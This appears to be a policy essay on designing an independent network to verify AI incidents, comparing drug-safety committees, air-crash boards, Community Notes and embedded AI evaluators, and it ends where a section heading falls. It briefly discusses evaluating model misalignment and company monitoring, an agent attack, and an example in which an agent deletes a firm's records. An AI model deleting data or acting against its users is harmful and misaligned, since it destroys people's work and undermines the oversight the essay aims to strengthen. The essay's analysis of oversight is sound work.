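The average mostly reflects 35 trials in which the local assessors did not know who had received which treatment. In two trials they did know, and the committee assessed events identified by someone else. The ratio in those two trials was 0.76, which suggests that the local assessors favoured the new treatment, although the interval ran from 0.48 to 1.12. In ten other trials, the committee saw only events identified by assessors who knew the treatment, and the ratio was 1.11. The difference between these groups was statistically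 significant, but two trials are a weak basis for any rule.

This evidence is more encouraging for an AI network than the average suggests. Committees seem to help most when the people who first describe an incident know whose product was involved and have money at stake. With AI incidents, the first is always true and the second often is. A trial also needs only the comparison between two groups to be right, so mistakes about individual patients can cancel out, but a network that wrongly blames one vendor and wrongly clears another has still judged both incorrectly.

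The definition a committee applies can matter more than who sits on it. In a trial of the leukaemia drug ponatinib, local investigators' reports implied that 25% of the 449 patients had a blocked artery. *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial* (Januzzi, Garasic and colleagues, 2022) reports that a committee later reviewed 490 events under stricter definitions and confirmed blockages in 17% of patients. Two reviewers judged each event, and disagreements went to a third reviewer and then to a panel. The original count had included vague symptoms such as chest pain and cold hands, so the lower figure may well be more accurate. But the drug's manufacturer, which benefited from a lower figure, paid for the review, and it took place years after the first results. An AI incident network should set its definitions before it knows which companies they will help.

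In small cases, staff can hide the vendor's name from reviewers of AI incidents by replacing it in the files, but this would not have worked for the Hugging Face attack.

### Voting and recording dissent

Some decisions need a larger group because they depend on how to weigh evidence that everyone has already seen. The EU's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) recommends what to do when a medicine may be causing harm. Its procedure is in the European Medicines Agency's *Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee Rules of Procedure* (2021).

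The committee appoints one member as rapporteur, or lead assessor, and sometimes a second as co-rapporteur. The rapporteur studies the data, writes an assessment report and proposes a recommendation. Members try to reach consensus. If they cannot, the recommendation needs votes from more than half of all members entitled to vote, including absent ones. Members must vote for or against, unless a declared conflict of interest prevents them from voting.

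Each of the 27 EU countries appoints a voting member, and the European Commission appoints eight more, including one for patients and one for health professionals. When all 35 seats are filled, at least 24 members must take part and at least 18 must vote in favour for a proposal to pass. If only 24 take part, three-quarters of them must therefore agree. If a proposal fails in a formal referral, the existing regulatory position continues.

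Members who disagree must explain why in writing, and the agency publishes their names and reasons with the recommendation. This makes it harder to dissent merely to please someone, and it lets outsiders judge whether the minority had the better argument. It could also discourage members from dissenting if their employer depends on the company involved, so the network's independence rules need to address that risk.

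In some procedures, a company can ask the committee to re-examine a recommendation. A different rapporteur, who has no earlier report to defend, then leads the work, but considers only the points the company raised and the data that existed at the time of the original recommendation. The company therefore chooses what the committee looks at again, and patients have no equivalent right.

The NTSB also votes. Its members, up to five, consider a staff draft at a public meeting, and any member can publish a separate statement with the final report. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The board agreed that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots, but could not establish how much. Deborah Hersman, then its chair, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor, and the other two members did not. Hersman's published statement let readers see that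 the members disagreed only about how much weight to give the pilots' fatigue.

People with a direct interest in an investigation can petition the NTSB to reconsider its findings if they have new evidence or can show that the findings were wrong. New evidence changed the board's explanation of a 1989 accident in which a cargo door tore off a United Airlines jet near Hawaii and nine passengers died. The NTSB first attributed the accident to a door that had not latched properly. After the US Navy recovered the door from the seabed, the board issued a new report in 1992, which blamed a faulty switch or wiring for unlatching the door after ground staff had closed it.

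An AI incident network should combine the two kinds of review. Either party could ask for reconsideration by presenting new evidence or identifying a specific error, and a different lead would handle the request. A strict time limit would be a mistake, because a missing backup or session record may turn up late.

### Sending out a draft for comment

Disagreements in international investigations are harder to settle because no single board can outvote the others. Under Annex 13, the state leading an investigation sends its draft report to the other states involved and normally gives them 60 days to comment. It must then either change the draft to reflect a comment or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comment to the final report. Only specific technical objections can be appended.

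A version of the Annex 13 rule would improve on the arrangement at OpenAI, where readers could not see how the company's comments had changed the report. The network would publish a company's unresolved objections, so investigators would be under less pressure to soften the text. The network should also list the comments it accepted and the changes it made in response, which Annex 13 does not require.

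The crash of EgyptAir flight 990 shows how sharply two investigation boards can still disagree. The Boeing 767 dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, soon after leaving New York, killing all 217 people on board. Because it crashed in international waters, Egypt, as the state of registry, had the right to lead the investigation, but delegated it to the NTSB.

The recorders indicated that the relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and the nose dropped. The captain returned and tried to pull up, but the two elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, moved in opposite directions. The NTSB tested possible mechanical failures and found none that matched the recorded flight. In 2002 it attributed the crash to the relief first officer's "flight control inputs", but said it had not determined the reason for them.

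Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected the NTSB's conclusion. It argued that the relief first officer had not crashed the aircraft deliberately and that a fault in the elevator controls was a plausible explanation. The NTSB published Egypt's comments with its own report, so readers can compare the two arguments. The NTSB's argument is stronger because the agency tested the possibility of an elevator fault against the recorded data. But no neutral body decided between them, and each country had an interest in the answer because the airline was Egyptian and the manufacturer American.

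Even the exchange of comments failed in the investigation of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Ethiopia led the investigation, and the United States took part as the state of design and manufacture.

Ethiopian and US investigators agreed that MCAS played a central role. The NTSB also wanted the report to analyse how the pilots handled the emergency, including their use of engine thrust and manual trim. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022 without appending the NTSB's current comments and, according to the NTSB, only linked to an outdated version. The NTSB then published its comments itself, and so did the French investigation bureau, which had also taken part.

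They also disagreed about a physical fact. Ethiopia's report attributed the bad sensor reading to electrical problems in the aircraft. The NTSB replied in January 2023 that the evidence did not support this and that the sensor had most likely hit a bird. Such a question should be easier to settle than how much blame the pilots deserve, because each cause would leave a different pattern in the recorded data.

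Annex 13 obliged Ethiopia to deal with the comments, but nobody could force it to. An AI network can avoid this failure if its coordinator, not the lead investigator, publishes the comments. For a dispute like the one over EgyptAir 990, it could also bring in a panel drawn from members in countries with no stake in the case. The panel would decide only which explanation fits the evidence better and which test would distinguish between them.

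### Agreement between people who usually disagree

On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, which are short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear.

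The method comes from the software that online shops and streaming services use to predict what a customer will like. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the system under its original name, explains that it departs from the usual purpose, because it looks for notes with broad appeal instead of tailoring them to each person. It predicts every rating as:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

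A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The terms are:

- *μ*, the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful
- *i*ᵤ, how generous this rater is
- *i*ₙ, how helpful the note is once the other terms have explained what they can
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints.

The system estimates the positions from patterns in the ratings rather than asking raters for their politics. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions, *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ, is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval, so the approval adds less to *i*ₙ. X shows the note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and the note passes further checks.

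Suppose *μ* is 0.2, every rater is of average generosity (*i*ᵤ = 0), and each rater's position is either +1 or −1. All 90 raters at +1 find a note helpful, and all 10 at −1 find it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings exactly with *i*ₙ = 0.3 and *f*ₙ = 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. That *i*ₙ is too low for X to show the note, even though 90% of raters found it helpful. If 80% of each side had found it helpful, *i*ₙ would be 0.6 and X could show it.

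The real system also pulls *i*ₙ towards zero when a note has few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) estimates that *k* ratings multiply the raw score by *k* ÷ (*k* + 8.97), so the note with a raw score of 0.6 would need at least 18 ratings to pass. This protects against a few friends promoting a bad note, but many good notes never attract enough raters. Among 529,847 notes that failed only on score, Laprevotte found that about a third would have passed with more ratings of the same quality.

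Most notes therefore never appear. According to Laprevotte, X shows about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the original post. Meta's version shows 6%. Earlier studies found that about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by the time a note appeared. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first circulated.

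The notes that do appear seem to be accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and others in which notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. Small, politically balanced crowds have also matched professional fact-checkers, but that is a modest standard because fact-checkers often disagree with each other. In a 2021 study in *Science Advances*, which The Washington Stand summarises, three professional fact-checkers rated 207 articles and all agreed on only 49.3% of them (kappa 0.38).

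The system has weaknesses that would matter more in a dispute with money at stake. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes that others found helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that raters may receive negative feedback for supporting a note that the system later classifies as unhelpful, which could discourage them from giving an unpopular but correct opinion. The model also puts everyone on a single scale, but in AI disputes, people who agree about regulation may disagree about how agents work. X keeps the single scale to avoid reading too much into limited data, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026).

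Most importantly, raters can judge only what they can see. A politically balanced group of thousands could not tell from public posts whether an employee asked an agent to delete some records. Broad agreement among them would show only that both sides found an answer acceptable. This is still useful when the facts are settled and the disagreement is about how to describe them fairly.

### Which procedure suits which dispute

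The deleted-records case could involve disputes over fact, cause and wording, and each calls for a different procedure.

| Dispute | Example | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Did the employee type the instruction before the agent deleted the records? | Two reviewers read the logs separately, and a third decides if they disagree |
| Cause | Did the vague instruction matter more than the agent's failure to ask for confirmation? | Reviewers grade each factor separately, discuss reruns and then vote, with signed dissents |
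| Wording | Should the summary say that the agent "erased" the records or "carried out a deletion"? | Both parties comment on a draft, and the network tests the summary on readers from opposing groups |

Reviewers should point to the entries they rely on before voting on a factual dispute, because one of them may have missed a line. For disputes over cause, a panel of five could follow PRAC and require three votes whether or not everyone attends. If no explanation won three votes, the finding should be "undetermined". PRAC's default of keeping the existing position would be unfair here because it would in practice favour whichever account the public had heard first.

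A network could test the wording of its summaries with a much simpler method than X's model, which needs far more raters than a network would have. It might show a summary to ten people who work for AI companies and ten who work for consumer groups, and rewrite it unless at least seven in each group considered it fair. Their votes should never change a finding, because a company could then bargain to have an unwelcome fact removed.

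"Undetermined" is also the right finding when at least two explanations fit all the surviving evidence and nobody can obtain the record that would distinguish them. To check this, the lead could ask each reviewer what evidence would change their mind. If they name a record that still exists, the network should try to get it before deciding. If the record is gone, the question is undetermined. If no record would change their minds, the reviewers disagree about how to weigh the evidence, and a vote with published dissents would describe that disagreement more accurately than "undetermined".

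A finding of "undetermined" should cover as little as possible. The NTSB determined what the relief first officer on EgyptAir 990 did but not why. If the vendor in the deleted-records case had lost its session record, the network could still find that the agent ran the command and that the firm lost its data, and leave open only whether an employee had asked for the deletion. The network should also report who held the missing record and whether it disappeared before or after the preservation request. Otherwise a company could turn a damaging finding into an undetermined one by deleting a file.

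## Keeping investigators independent

Votes and published dissents mean little if the company under investigation chose the people voting or decided what they could read. "Independent" can describe four separate things about an investigator:

- appointment: who chooses the investigators, and who can dismiss them
- access: whether they can get evidence without the consent of the people they are investigating
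- money: whether their income depends on those people
- publication: whether anyone else can block, edit or delay their findings.

An investigator can be independent in some ways but not others. A newspaper reporter writing about OpenAI doesn't answer to anyone there, but sees only what sources pass on. The outside team that examined the Hugging Face attack took no payment, but OpenAI controlled its access and could redact its report. Almost every oversight body depends on some funder, so these bodies differ mainly in who appoints them, what they can access and who controls what they publish.

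### Fact-checkers who certify each other

The Poynter Institute, a US journalism nonprofit, runs the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checking organisations against a code of principles. Signatories commit to non-partisanship, to openness about their sources, funding and methods, and to honest corrections. An applicant submits published fact-checks and documents about its ownership and staff. An outside assessor, often a journalism academic who knows the country, checks these against detailed criteria and writes a report. The network's advisory board then votes on the application. Signatories must reapply when their certification expires, which was originally after a year.

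Anyone can complain that a signatory has broken the code, and the board can suspend or expel an organisation that has. Meta requires its fact-checking partners to be certified, so an organisation that loses certification can also lose its work with Meta. In August 2023, during Australia's referendum campaign on an Indigenous advisory body, Meta suspended RMIT FactLab, a university fact-checking unit in Melbourne. The unit had kept rating posts for eight months after its certification lapsed in December 2022.

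European fact-checkers set up a parallel system in 2022, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, with its own code on methods, ethics and transparency. Outside experts assess each applicant, and a governing body elected by the members decides whether to admit it.

Both systems are open to the objection that members judge their peers. Many of the IFCN's board members have come from organisations that the network certifies. Poynter also owns PolitiFact, a signatory, and Angie Drobnic Holan edited PolitiFact before becoming the network's director in 2023. A board member can abstain from votes on their own employer, but still votes on organisations whose staff may vote on that employer next year.

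For routine renewals, defenders can fairly point out that few outsiders know enough about fact-checking to judge it, and that the outside assessor's report limits what the board can get away with. These points are weaker for expulsions, which are rare and awkward and tend to involve someone the board members know. An AI incident network could keep the outside assessors and give most membership votes to people who don't investigate AI incidents, such as retired judges, financial auditors and consumer representatives.

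Fact-checkers do well on appointment and publication because politicians cannot choose who checks their speeches or edit the results. Fact-checkers have no special access, but they seldom need it.

### Accident boards and the companies that help them

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the US Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, so investigators might have had to criticise their own department. In 1974 Congress made the board a separate agency. Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* quotes the statute's reasoning that no agency could do such work unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other".

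The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one political party. By law, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In May 2025 the White House nevertheless dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Brown sued, and whether fixed terms protect investigators depends on whether courts enforce them.

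The NTSB has strong legal powers to obtain evidence but too few people to use them in every case. Its aviation office has about 120 staff for more than 1,200 accidents and incidents a year. Featherston and Sterman found that between 2015 and 2023 the board sent nobody to the scene of at least 21.8% of fatal accidents in an average year. Excluding the pandemic year of 2020, which inflates that figure, the average is still roughly 15%. FAA staff often do the work at the scene instead, even though the FAA certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so it may have contributed to the accident. The NTSB's Joe Sedor replied that the board controls the investigation throughout and does not delegate it.

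Under the American party system, manufacturers, airlines and unions also supply experts to an investigation. The FAA takes part by law, and the NTSB invites the rest. An engineer from Boeing might help to interpret a flight recorder or examine a valve. Each party signs a promise to cooperate and to share everything it learns with the NTSB. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they can propose findings but don't write the report. The NTSB gets expertise it could not afford to employ, but the experts' employers may face lawsuits over the accident's cause.

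TWA flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded that vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited, probably because of a short circuit outside the tank. Air-conditioning units under the tank had heated the fuel, which made the vapour easier to ignite. Boeing had studied this heating in 1980 for the US Air Force, which flew a military version of the 747. The NTSB did not receive the study until 1999, after it had flown its own tests in a 747 to measure how hot the tank became. Boeing said that its commercial aircraft staff had not known about their military colleagues' work.

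Boeing's explanation may be true, since large companies do lose track of old studies. But the investigators had no way to know the study existed, so they could not have asked for it by name. An AI developer could just as easily fail to mention an internal test from two years earlier in which an agent deleted files. A network should ask each party to search for earlier tests and warnings about the same kind of failure, and to name the person who did the search.

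The NTSB asked the research organisation RAND to review the party system, and RAND reported in 2000. It found that the system worked well enough in most cases but could be unreliable in complex accidents, where the manufacturer's design may be in question and the lawsuits are large. Featherston and Sterman quote RAND's warning that the conflict of interest "may jeopardize, or be perceived to jeopardize" an investigation's integrity. RAND recommended keeping the parties and bringing in more outside experts, for instance from universities and government laboratories.

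The NTSB can also punish parties. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot software, because Tesla had published its own account of the evidence before the board checked it. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of the Alaska Airlines blowout after a Boeing executive discussed the case with reporters. These penalties matter to a company that wants to know what the investigators are finding.

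A verification network will need a version of the party system, because often only the vendor's engineers can explain what an entry in a session record means. The network should also consult an expert with no connection to either side on each disputed technical point. It should not adopt the NTSB's rule that victims and their families cannot be parties to an investigation, because in the deleted-records case the firm that lost its data also holds half the evidence.

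### A board that one memo could dismiss

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest US attempt to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. Its members were government officials and people from companies such as Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon, and it had no power to compel evidence.

The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a Chinese break-in to email accounts that Microsoft hosted for US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair, worked for Google, a direct competitor of Microsoft, and recused herself. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, served as deputy chair for that review. The recusal removed the most obvious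 conflict, but other members also worked in an industry that sells security products to Microsoft's customers.

The board's weakest point was how its members were appointed. Biden's order had required it to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several government departments, but the board examined a flaw in the widely used Log4j software instead and never reviewed SolarWinds. In January 2025, on the first day of the new administration, the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had got into US telephone companies.

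Congress created the NTSB by statute, so officials could not have closed it with a memo. AI proposals often start with an executive order and a department's budget instead, probably because these are quicker to arrange. A private network would be safer from a change of government but more exposed to pressure from its funders.

### Graded restrictions for medical experts

Most people who understand a new medicine well have worked with a company that makes one. The European Medicines Agency therefore restricts what each expert may do, depending on the expert's role, the kind of interest they have and how recent it is. Its experts declare jobs, consultancies, shares, research grants and patents, and the agency publishes the declarations.

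Someone who works for a drug company or owns shares in one cannot take part. Selling the shares ends that restriction at once, but most other interests still count for three years after they end. An expert who held an executive post at a company, or led the development of a medicine, must stay out of decisions about that company or medicine for their whole term. Committee chairs and lead assessors face stricter limits than ordinary members. If the committee needs the knowledge of an expert who has a conflict, the expert can appear as a witness and answer questions but cannot join the discussion that follows.

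Courts can enforce these standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorize Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence, because one of the experts consulted on it was also leading research on a rival product. An AI network should ask reviewers about any work for a developer's competitors, since a reviewer can gain from a harsh finding as well as a lenient one.

The agency also does well on access and publication. Companies must supply their data to get a medicine approved. They can ask the agency to black out commercial secrets in the documents it publishes, but the agency decides, whereas in AI the company usually does.

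### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement they call embedding. These evaluators assess risks in general, but the companies would probably rely on the same people and contracts after an incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

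In October, under an older agreement, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal report on the risk from its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped them from publishing it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

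Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", partly because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, but readers could not examine some of the evidence that had made METR more critical.

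A week earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, although their chief executives had publicly promised editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch the evaluators work. Another source pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect is often what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

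The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were better than its earlier ones. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). It kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic also expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*). These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. It gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

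METR's first assessment with this greater access, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. After an earlier pilot with four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could report that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed without a note. Greater access seems to have given METR more information that Anthropic would not publish.

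METR corrected the public record despite the redactions. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

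Readers still had to take METR's word for much of this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned against that in September. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator cannot simply certify that a company has passed, and other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. Her argument applies less strongly to incidents, since whether an employee typed a particular instruction is a simpler question than how dangerous a model might become, but it applies fully to disputes about why an agent acted as it did.

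On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

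| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six staff | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report; METR can say whether they affected its findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
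| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six staff over four months | As above, but OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; remarks by employees need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected internal tests, for six weeks from December | As above, and no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
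| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these restrictions for incident work. Under Transluce's terms, someone investigating the Hugging Face attack could not have published any results about the internal model that ran most of the agents.

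A right to delay publication is easier to defend, because a report might describe a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a company could hold a report back until nobody was interested. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does at least set out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report. The committee is separate from the managers whose work Transluce assesses, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure.

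OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. A company needs a check like this before it lets outsiders read its confidential files. To stop companies from rejecting people for being too critical, a network could require a written reason for each refusal and publish the number of refusals.

An investigator's right to describe the limits of its work has already proved useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of its agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the project so much that it might not reach a definite answer about whether models would act against their users. Without that right, the public might have read an inconclusive report as reassuring.

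### The dismissals at OpenAI

Investigators need employees who are willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made such employees harder to find. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

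The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak described being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

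Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still break a confidentiality rule in a particular message. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need the written policies, the messages and examples of how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar information. Whatever those records would show, an OpenAI engineer who heard about the dismissals may now hesitate to answer METR's questions.

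Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence, according to the statement Mowshowitz quotes. This protects OpenAI from having a junior engineer's guess reported as fact. But if an employee said that a manager had ignored a warning, and the warning was never written down, OpenAI could keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it, and Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined.

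A network should be free to report that an employee gave an account the company disputes, without naming the employee. Its agreement with each company should list the subjects employees may discuss and forbid the company from punishing anyone for answering questions about them. The employee and the company would then know the rules before the interview.

### A small pool of experts

The people in this dispute had already moved between evaluators and developers. Korbak and Balesni led *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading models' written reasoning, while Korbak was at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research. Both then joined OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses. Beth Barnes, a co-author of METR's October review of Anthropic, worked at OpenAI before founding METR.

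These moves help investigations in some ways, because a former employee knows which logs exist and which team to ask for them. But someone who hopes to work at a laboratory soon has a reason not to annoy it, and someone who left on bad terms may be too harsh. Business deals can create the same problem. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but few evaluators could ignore the possibility of such an offer from a company they were assessing.

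Social ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, since an auditor should not have lived with or dated the people whose accounts they check. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

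The last objection is the strongest, because no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access. But METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report is hard to reconcile with the claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check. The accountants' standard would also be difficult to apply today. Far fewer people can interpret an unreleased model's training records than can audit a bank, and many of them learned how at an AI laboratory.

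Suppose a network has 40 qualified reviewers and receives a case about one large developer. Eight of them worked there in the past two years, five own its shares or have a partner on its staff, and seven belong to an organisation that is embedded there. If these groups don't overlap and the network excludes all of them, 20 reviewers remain. Excluding anyone who worked there in the past five years, rather than two, might remove another six and leave 14. Each extra restriction removes some conflicts but makes it harder to find someone with the right skills.

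The laboratories' own rules could shrink the pool further. One proposal in the talks that Reuters described would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also tie each evaluator more closely to a single company and prevent anyone from comparing two companies' practices firsthand. An evaluation organisation could provide much of the same protection by keeping a separate team for each company.

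### Rules that outsiders could check

No one can test a promise to be impartial, so a network should prefer rules that a journalist or a losing party could check for themselves.

| Rule | What it requires | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | No cases about a company within two years of working for it, and no job there for a year after a case | Compare published employment dates with the dates of cases |
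| Case-by-case recusal | Reviewers declare jobs, shares, grants, close relationships and work for competitors; someone else decides whether they may take part | Read the declarations and the reasons for each decision |
| Random assignment | A draw among everyone eligible with the right skills | Repeat the draw from published inputs |
| Redaction log | A public entry for every passage that a company removes or delays | Count the gaps in the report and compare them with the log |

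The periods of one and two years are a compromise. The European Medicines Agency's three years might be better in principle, but the agency recruits from a much larger profession. If a reviewer with a conflict has knowledge that nobody else has, the network could copy the agency's rule for witnesses and let that person answer questions but not vote.

Random assignment limits what a developer can gain from being friendly to a few reviewers. Suppose 4 of the 20 eligible reviewers hope to work for the developer. If the developer chose two reviewers, it could pick both from those four. In a random draw, the chance that both would come from the four is (4 ÷ 20) × (3 ÷ 19), or about 3%. The chance of drawing at least one of them would still be about 37%, which is a good reason to have the two reviewers work separately.

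To make the random draw checkable, the network could publish a numbered list of eligible reviewers and name a future national lottery draw. Once the lottery result came out, anyone could put it into a published formula and get the same two reviewers' numbers. The network could steer the result only by manipulating the list, and the recusal decisions would show why anyone had been left off. Some cases need a skill that only one or two reviewers have. For those, the coordinator could appoint one reviewer directly, give the reason in writing and draw the other at random.

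A redaction log could build on METR's November assessment, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Each entry in the network's log would give the place in the report, the general type of information, who asked for its removal, the reason, and whether a finding depends on it. An entry might read: "Section 4, number of training runs, removed at the vendor's request as a trade secret; the finding on cause does not depend on it." The log should also record delays, and a delay to allow time to fix a security flaw should be limited to perhaps 30 days.

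Readers cannot tell from the log alone whether its descriptions are honest. A second member, drawn at random and bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read the full report and check each entry. If that member thought a redaction had changed the meaning of a finding, the network would publish the objection beside it.

Most of these rules would be easy to apply in the deleted-records case, because the vendor is small and few reviewers will have worked for it. But the vendor's agent runs on a model from a much larger developer, so the coordinator should also ask reviewers about their ties to that developer. The developer would benefit if the network blamed the loss on the vendor's settings or the employee's instruction instead of the model.

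## Paying for the work

Choosing reviewers at random does little good if a funder who dislikes their findings can close the network. Every way of paying for investigations gives somebody that power and gives the investigators a reason to favor one side.

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | What it tempts investigators to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a technology platform | The platform, at short notice | Take the cases the platform wants and go easy on the platform |
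| Fees set by law | The legislature, when it renews them | Please the companies that help to negotiate the renewal |
| Sales of data and services | Customers, usually a few at a time | Put effort into whatever sells |
| Public budget | The government and legislature, every year | Avoid embarrassing the people who set the budget |
| Donations | Donors, when a grant ends | Pick cases that interest donors |
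| Volunteers and borrowed staff | The volunteers, or the employer who lends the staff | Do the interesting work and leave the rest |

### Platform money

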